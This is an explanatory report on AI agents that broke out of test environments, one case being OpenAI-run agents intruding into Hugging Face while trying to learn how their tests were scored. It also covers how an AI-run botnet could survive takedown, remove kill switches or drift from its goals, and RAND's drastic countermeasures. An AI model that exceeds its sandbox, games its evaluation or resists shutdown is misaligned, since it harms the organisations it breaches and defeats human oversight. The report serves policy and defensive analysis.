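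METR's independence also had limits. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation could cover and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged a worry that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. Because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, its staff used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered some of the attackers, for much of the analysis, and found mistakes in its work.

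Hugging Face had concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. METR could read the agents' reasoning, and it found that they mostly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, because many already believed that their tasks were impossible. A defender who has only a record of commands can easily get the motive wrong, and may then misjudge what an AI system will do after it loses access.

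*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) treats both companies' factual claims as preliminary unless independently confirmed. METR's later report confirms some of the claims about the agents. Siddik also reviews Anthropic's disclosure of three incidents in which its models, working in another company's test environment, reached the internet and got into real organisations' systems. The prompt had described the environment as an offline simulation. Siddik warns that these disclosures cannot show how often such failures occur. They do make it less likely that the problem was unique to OpenAI.

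Police had almost no visible role in stopping the attack on Hugging Face. The company reported it to law enforcement, but the intrusion ended before the public knew about it. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under American hacking law, and compared the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988. Prosecutors won a conviction against the worm's author, but he was a student who had released it deliberately.

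### Why a criminal's system would be harder to stop

OpenAI owned the model, ran the agents and wanted them to stop. Once it knew what had happened, it could cancel their tasks and encrypt the model's files. Nobody could do the same to every copy of an open-weight model. OpenAI still needed nine days after making the connection to find the last running version, even with full control of its own systems. Police looking for copies on rented or hijacked machines would have no internal inventory to search.

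The agents' aim also made them easier to stop. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were trying to pass a test, and they pursued Hugging Face less once it had little that could help them do so. A criminal seeking money could keep giving agents the same target and replace any that stopped.

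Criminals have less computing power than a company like OpenAI. OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents on its own hardware. A criminal using an open-weight model would have to buy, rent or hijack enough powerful machines to run a similar operation. Renting leaves payment and account records that investigators can trace, and the owners of hijacked machines may notice that their processors are busy. But looking after a botnet would take far fewer agents than OpenAI's tests used, so a lack of computing power limits the scale of such attacks more than it prevents them.

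If the attacker had been a criminal with an open-weight model, Hugging Face could still have ended the intrusion on 13 July, because closing the flaws and replacing the credentials did not require OpenAI's help. But no one would have shut the model down the following week, so the agents could have looked for another way in or tried another company.

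## What forecasts and models say about an automated controller

No police force has yet had to shut down a network that an AI system runs by itself. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous cyber agent. They argued that AI tools could already handle nearly every stage of an attack separately, and that the main remaining difficulty was combining the stages. A year later, the agents that broke into Hugging Face combined many of the stages without anyone asking them to. The only evidence on whether such a system could also survive a takedown still comes from forecasts and simple models.

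### Why shutdown could become harder

A spare copy of an automated controller would help a botnet recover more than a spare server does. If police seize a botnet's C2 server and miss a backup, a person still has to decide what to do with the backup. A surviving copy of an AI controller would be able to rebuild the botnet itself. If there were copies in several countries, police would also have to act under several legal systems at nearly the same time, before the surviving copies replaced what was lost, and faster repair would leave them less time to do so.

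Encryption and the internet's lack of a central off switch add less to this argument. The encryption that protects online banking would hide a controller's instructions, but it already hides those of ordinary botnets, and analysts can still find their C2 servers from captured malware. Police disconnected the bots of Emotet and Kelihos without a global off switch.

Some governments may want a system that nobody can call off. Dubber and Lazar suggest that a state could build a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed the government or cut it off from its networks. They think this would appeal most to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Such a system would have to keep working after losing its operator, which is what a takedown tries to prevent. Dubber and Lazar base their argument on what states would gain, and they do not identify a state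 that is building one.

### What would hold it back

An AI system needs processors and electricity, and those are in buildings that police can enter. Dubber and Lazar therefore overstate the contrast between cyber agents and armed robots, which stop when they run out of fuel, ammunition or spare parts. The first models able to run long operations unaided might need tens or hundreds of high-end GPUs. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour each, 100 GPUs would cost $6,000 a day, or about $2.2 million a year. The Cutwail group might just have been able to pay that. Sality's operator stole an estimated $19,000 a year, which would pay for about three days.

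Two things weaken this limit. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of two or three each year, so a task that takes 100 GPUs now might take 11 to 25 in two years. A controller could also run on hijacked machines, as the laboratory worm was designed to do, although the owners can switch those machines off.

The system's objectives might also change. Conventional malware does what its code specifies, but an AI system interprets a goal and may pass its interpretation on to other copies. Over months, the copies' goals could diverge from what the operator wanted. This might make them more or less dangerous, and there is little evidence either way.

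An operator may also have built in a kill switch. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files around the world in 2017, contained one by accident, which halted the attack after seven hours. *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and that a worst-case version could have caused around $100 billion. Someone also used a kill switch to shut down Mozi, a botnet of household devices. An AI system able to change its own code might remove its kill switch, and an operator who fears that defenders will find the switch may leave it out.

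Even without a kill switch, defenders might not have to find every copy. Suppose each copy sets up a new one every eight days and survives for ten. It leaves 1.25 successors on average, so the population grows. If defenders shorten its life to six days, it leaves 0.75, and after ten generations about 6% of the original number remain. These invented numbers illustrate how constant pressure could keep such systems rare, much as policing limits cybercrime without ending it. Early systems might die out without much pressure if they could not earn enough to pay for their computing.

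That balance could fail if a government sheltered the machines, or if a system learned to improve itself faster than defenders could respond. It also would not apply to dormant copies, which can stay in storage without attracting attention.

### When it might become possible

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. If running a network unaided requires a horizon of about a month's work, or 192 hours, the date when a model could do it depends on the latest measured horizon and how quickly the horizon doubles.

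| Starting point | Assumed doubling time | Doublings needed | Month-long tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software tasks: 6 hours 34 minutes, GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 7 months | 4.9 | Late 2028 |
| Hacking tasks: 1 hour 20 minutes, around mid-2025 | 8 months | 7.2 | Spring 2030 |
| Software tasks: at least 16 hours, Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 4 months | At most 3.6 | Around May 2027 |

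The first two rows use the trends that METR and the UK AI Security Institute had published by early 2026, and give dates from 2028 to 2030. The third uses newer data. METR reported the 16-hour figure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on tasks that models complete 80% of the time. It also found that results on its own cyber tasks were ahead of the earlier trend. If hacking skills had doubled every four months since mid-2025, the date in the second row would move to late 2027.

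The range of 2028 to 2030 therefore looks too late for the technical skills it covers. But METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so nobody can currently check whether the remaining doublings are happening on schedule.

Success half the time is also a low standard. GPT-5.2's horizon was 6 hours 34 minutes at 50% reliability, but only 55 minutes at 80%. Closing that gap takes about 2.8 doublings, or 11 months at the faster rate and 20 at the slower one. Reliability matters more for some steps than others. A controller can try many vulnerable cameras and fail on most of them, but it may have only one chance to move its money before police freeze an account.

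The tests also leave out some skills a controller would need, such as hiding for months and paying its bills. The system can run unaided only once it is good enough at every skill it needs. The last of these to develop now seems more likely to be surviving a determined effort to remove the system, which is also the skill with the least data. Coordination seemed likely to be the last until hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised themselves on a message board.

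### A simple model of repair

The value of fast repair is easier to estimate. Suppose a botnet depends on one C2 server, which lasts U days before defenders take it down and takes R days to replace. The server is then available for U/(U+R) of the time. The table is an illustration, not an estimate for any real botnet.

| The server lasts | Replacement takes 2 days | Replacement takes 2 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
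| 10 days | 83% | 99% |
| 1 day | 33% | 92% |
| 10 hours | 17% | 83% |

The two replacement times are close to those of the booters seized in May 2023, with and without their operators' delay in registering a new domain. An automated controller could remove that delay without any advance in hacking skill.

Availability depends only on the ratio between U and R. If the controller repairs its server 24 times faster, defenders have to find each server 24 times faster to keep availability the same. In the table, that means cutting the time from ten days to ten hours, which few courts or hosting companies could manage for every server.

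Cutting U from ten days to one still helps defenders, even though the server stays up 92% of the time, because the controller has to replace it about 28 times a month instead of three. Each replacement requires an account, a payment or another hijacked machine, and each may give investigators a new lead.

The model also overstates the value of fast repairs to a botnet with backup servers. If a human operator keeps three servers that fail independently, and each is available 83% of the time, at least one is available 99.5% of the time. A careful person can therefore use spare servers to achieve the availability that an AI system would get from quick repairs.

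### When every path goes at once

The last calculation assumes that the three servers fail independently, which is false in a coordinated takedown because police try to seize them all on the same morning. The replacement time also stops mattering, because a new server is useful only if the bots can find it. An AI system could start one in two minutes and still have no way to tell the hijacked devices where it is.

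The outcome then depends on whether any route back to the bots remains. Suppose the bots have five ways of finding their controller, and defenders have a 90% chance of discovering and cutting each one. If the chances are independent, defenders cut all five 59% of the time. With ten routes, they cut all of them 35% of the time. In practice the chances are linked, because one captured bot may reveal every route written into its code, and one seized server may reveal the rest.

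Automation would help here mainly if it prepared more routes in advance, or infected new machines faster than the operators of Kelihos and Emotet did. Even the laboratory worm took days to spread through a small, vulnerable network, so recovery by reinfection would probably be slower than the two hours in the table.

To take down an AI-run network, police would also have to seize the machines that run the model. If they seized every C2 server but missed those machines, the controller could start rebuilding at once. Seizing only the machines that run the model would leave the bots with their last instructions and no new ones, unless a backup took over.

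### What automation removes and what it adds

| | Human operator | Automated controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working hours | Sleeps and takes holidays | Works as long as it has computing power |
| Arrest | May end the network | Stops the system only if it still needs the person |
| Repair | Often delayed by indecision | Possibly within minutes or hours |
| Limit on size | Number of skilled people | Number of processors |
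| What it depends on | Servers, suppliers and customers | The same, plus a model and hardware to run it |
| Mistakes | Vary from person to person | Likely to recur in every copy of a model |

An automated controller may matter most because it would let criminal groups run more networks. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of experts has done more than anything else to limit what cyber operations achieve, and that AI will ease it. He is writing about states, but criminal groups have the same shortage. A gang with two good engineers can manage only a limited number of networks. With an AI system, it could also run small networks that are not worth an engineer's time, and police would have more networks to investigate.

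However, if the controller were made of many copies of one model, the copies would differ from each other less than the members of a gang do. A decoy that fools one copy will probably fool most of the others. An error such as counting lost bots as recovered could also affect the whole network, whereas someone on a human team would be more likely to notice it.

Defenders who captured a copy of the language model could run it thousands of times on an isolated network to see how it responds to losing a server. They would still have less certainty than they had with Conficker, whose future domain names they could calculate. The tests would show only what the model usually does, and its response may change with the situation.

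An automated controller that rents out its botnet still needs customers, and it may need people to turn stolen data into money. Police could arrest those people even if the network had no human operator.

### Cutting off computing and money

Identity checks by cloud providers would make it harder for a controller to rent machines. In RepliBench's 2025 tests, AI agents could set up cloud machines but failed completely at identity checks. Newer models may do better, particularly at producing convincing documents. A human accomplice could also pass the check, but police could then question that person. Stolen credentials, like the keys Storm-2139 used, are a bigger problem because the real customer has already passed the check. Providers therefore also have to notice when an established customer starts using far more computing power.

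Payment controls have a similar gap. Banks must verify that an account belongs to a person or a registered organisation, and an AI system is neither. But anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet without an identity check, and some sellers of computing power accept cryptocurrency. Investigators can still trace the payments and ask exchanges to freeze them, but they have to be quick. After North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, they laundered $160 million, about 11% of the total, within 48 hours. A small network would need only a tiny fraction of that to keep running.

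Closing accounts works only against hosted models, and its effect may not last. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best hosted models by months rather than years, so a criminal who loses access to a hosted model may soon be able to replace it with an open-weight model that isn't much weaker.

Disrupting the network cuts off the bots whichever model is in control, since most of them run fixed code and still have to find their controller. It can also slow the controller's recovery if the model has to be copied to another machine. WannaCry's main program was about 3.6 megabytes, while Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from 2024, takes up about 812 gigabytes, more than 200,000 times as much. Copying it over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 18 hours. A two-hour replacement time is plausible for a C2 server, but not for moving a model of that size over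 such a connection. Smaller models move faster, and a copy already in place doesn't need to be moved. A transfer of hundreds of gigabytes from an office server is also much easier to notice than a few megabytes of malware.

Defenders can use AI to shorten U, but faster malware analysis, which Microsoft reported in the StealC and Amadey case, speeds up only part of a takedown. If a server survives for ten days because analysis takes five and the court and hosting company take another five, instant analysis cuts U to five days. Any further reduction would have to come from faster court orders or standing arrangements with hosting companies, such as the long-running injunctions Microsoft already uses.

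AI can also reduce the number of vulnerable machines. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, an American military research agency, automated systems found 86% of the flaws that organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and fixed 68%, at an average cost of $152 a task. But organisations still have to install the fixes. Verizon reported in 2024 that they took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting, while attackers started exploiting such flaws after an average of five days. Hospitals, for example, cannot easily switch off equipment to update it. Finding flaws faster could even make the problem worse for a while, because attackers can use a published fix to work out where the flaw was.

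Controls on computing will probably matter most in the first years, when a capable model needs many expensive processors. They will become less effective as the same performance needs fewer machines. Bots will still need to find their controller, which is a reason to keep investing in sinkholes and cooperation between registries.

### Drastic options

If all these measures failed against an AI system that threatened lives on a large scale, a government might consider attacking the infrastructure itself. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American research institute RAND, assesses attacks that the United States might carry out quickly and alone. It considers only an AI system that has spread or will spread worldwide and presents an imminent, catastrophic danger. Nobody would use these options against a botnet that steals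 passwords, but they show how little a government could do if the ordinary measures stopped working.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that their electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. The peak field is about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, and large data centres may have good shielding. The attack could damage homes and the power grid more than the computers it was meant to destroy.

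Vermeer also estimates that the pulse from one explosion would exceed 75% of its peak field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the first few for an attack and retaliate. If the AI survived on protected machines, people would have crippled their own ability to fight it.

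Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but no one organisation can do it. Vermeer looks at three ways to try.

- **Routing:** The largest network operators could withdraw the routes that tell other networks how to reach them. Nearly all of them would have to do this together, and many are outside the United States.
- **Domain names:** Twelve organisations run the root servers at the top of the domain name system, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. If all the root servers went down, stored records would keep many names working for about a day. An AI system could avoid the problem by using numerical addresses.
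- **Physical connections:** The world has more than 1,000 internet exchange points and over 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

Losing domain names might disrupt a controller's bots more than the controller itself. An infected camera that looks for one fixed name would stay disconnected, while the AI system could try something else. This is a reason to suspend the botnet's own names, which police can already do without taking other people's domains offline.

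Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would still have to remove it from each machine and organise this without the internet. Meanwhile, payment systems, emergency services and power companies would lose connections they rely on.

The other possibility is to release software that competes with the AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread through computers and use up the processing power the AI needs. He also considers a "hunter/killer" AI that would find copies of the target and delete them. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the target might have to scavenge for hardware. But the hunter would have to adapt and break into machines around the world, and the freedom it needed to win might also let it escape human control. A kill switch would help people shut it down afterwards, but the opposing AI might find the switch and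 use it first.

He thinks such software is more likely to work than the other two options, though it remains highly speculative. It would also go far beyond any remote cleaning a judge has approved. Each of the FBI's uninstallers did one known task on machines infected with one known piece of malware, and officials could test it first, whereas nobody could test a hunter/killer AI on every system it might encounter.

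A government would also need to know what was attacking before it chose any of these measures. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise whose participants played senior American security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that identifying the source was essential to deciding how other countries should respond. Hugging Face could close its security flaws without knowing which model was attacking, but a government would have poor grounds for cutting submarine cables without that knowledge.

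Vermeer deliberately left out smaller measures, such as cutting the power to a particular data centre. He says they would probably be better when authorities know which machines to target, because they cause less damage and carry less risk of retaliation. He therefore puts most emphasis on preventing such a crisis and planning with other countries beforehand. With agreements in place, local authorities could disconnect machines in many countries within hours. A government that started negotiating during the attack would be limited to what it could do alone.
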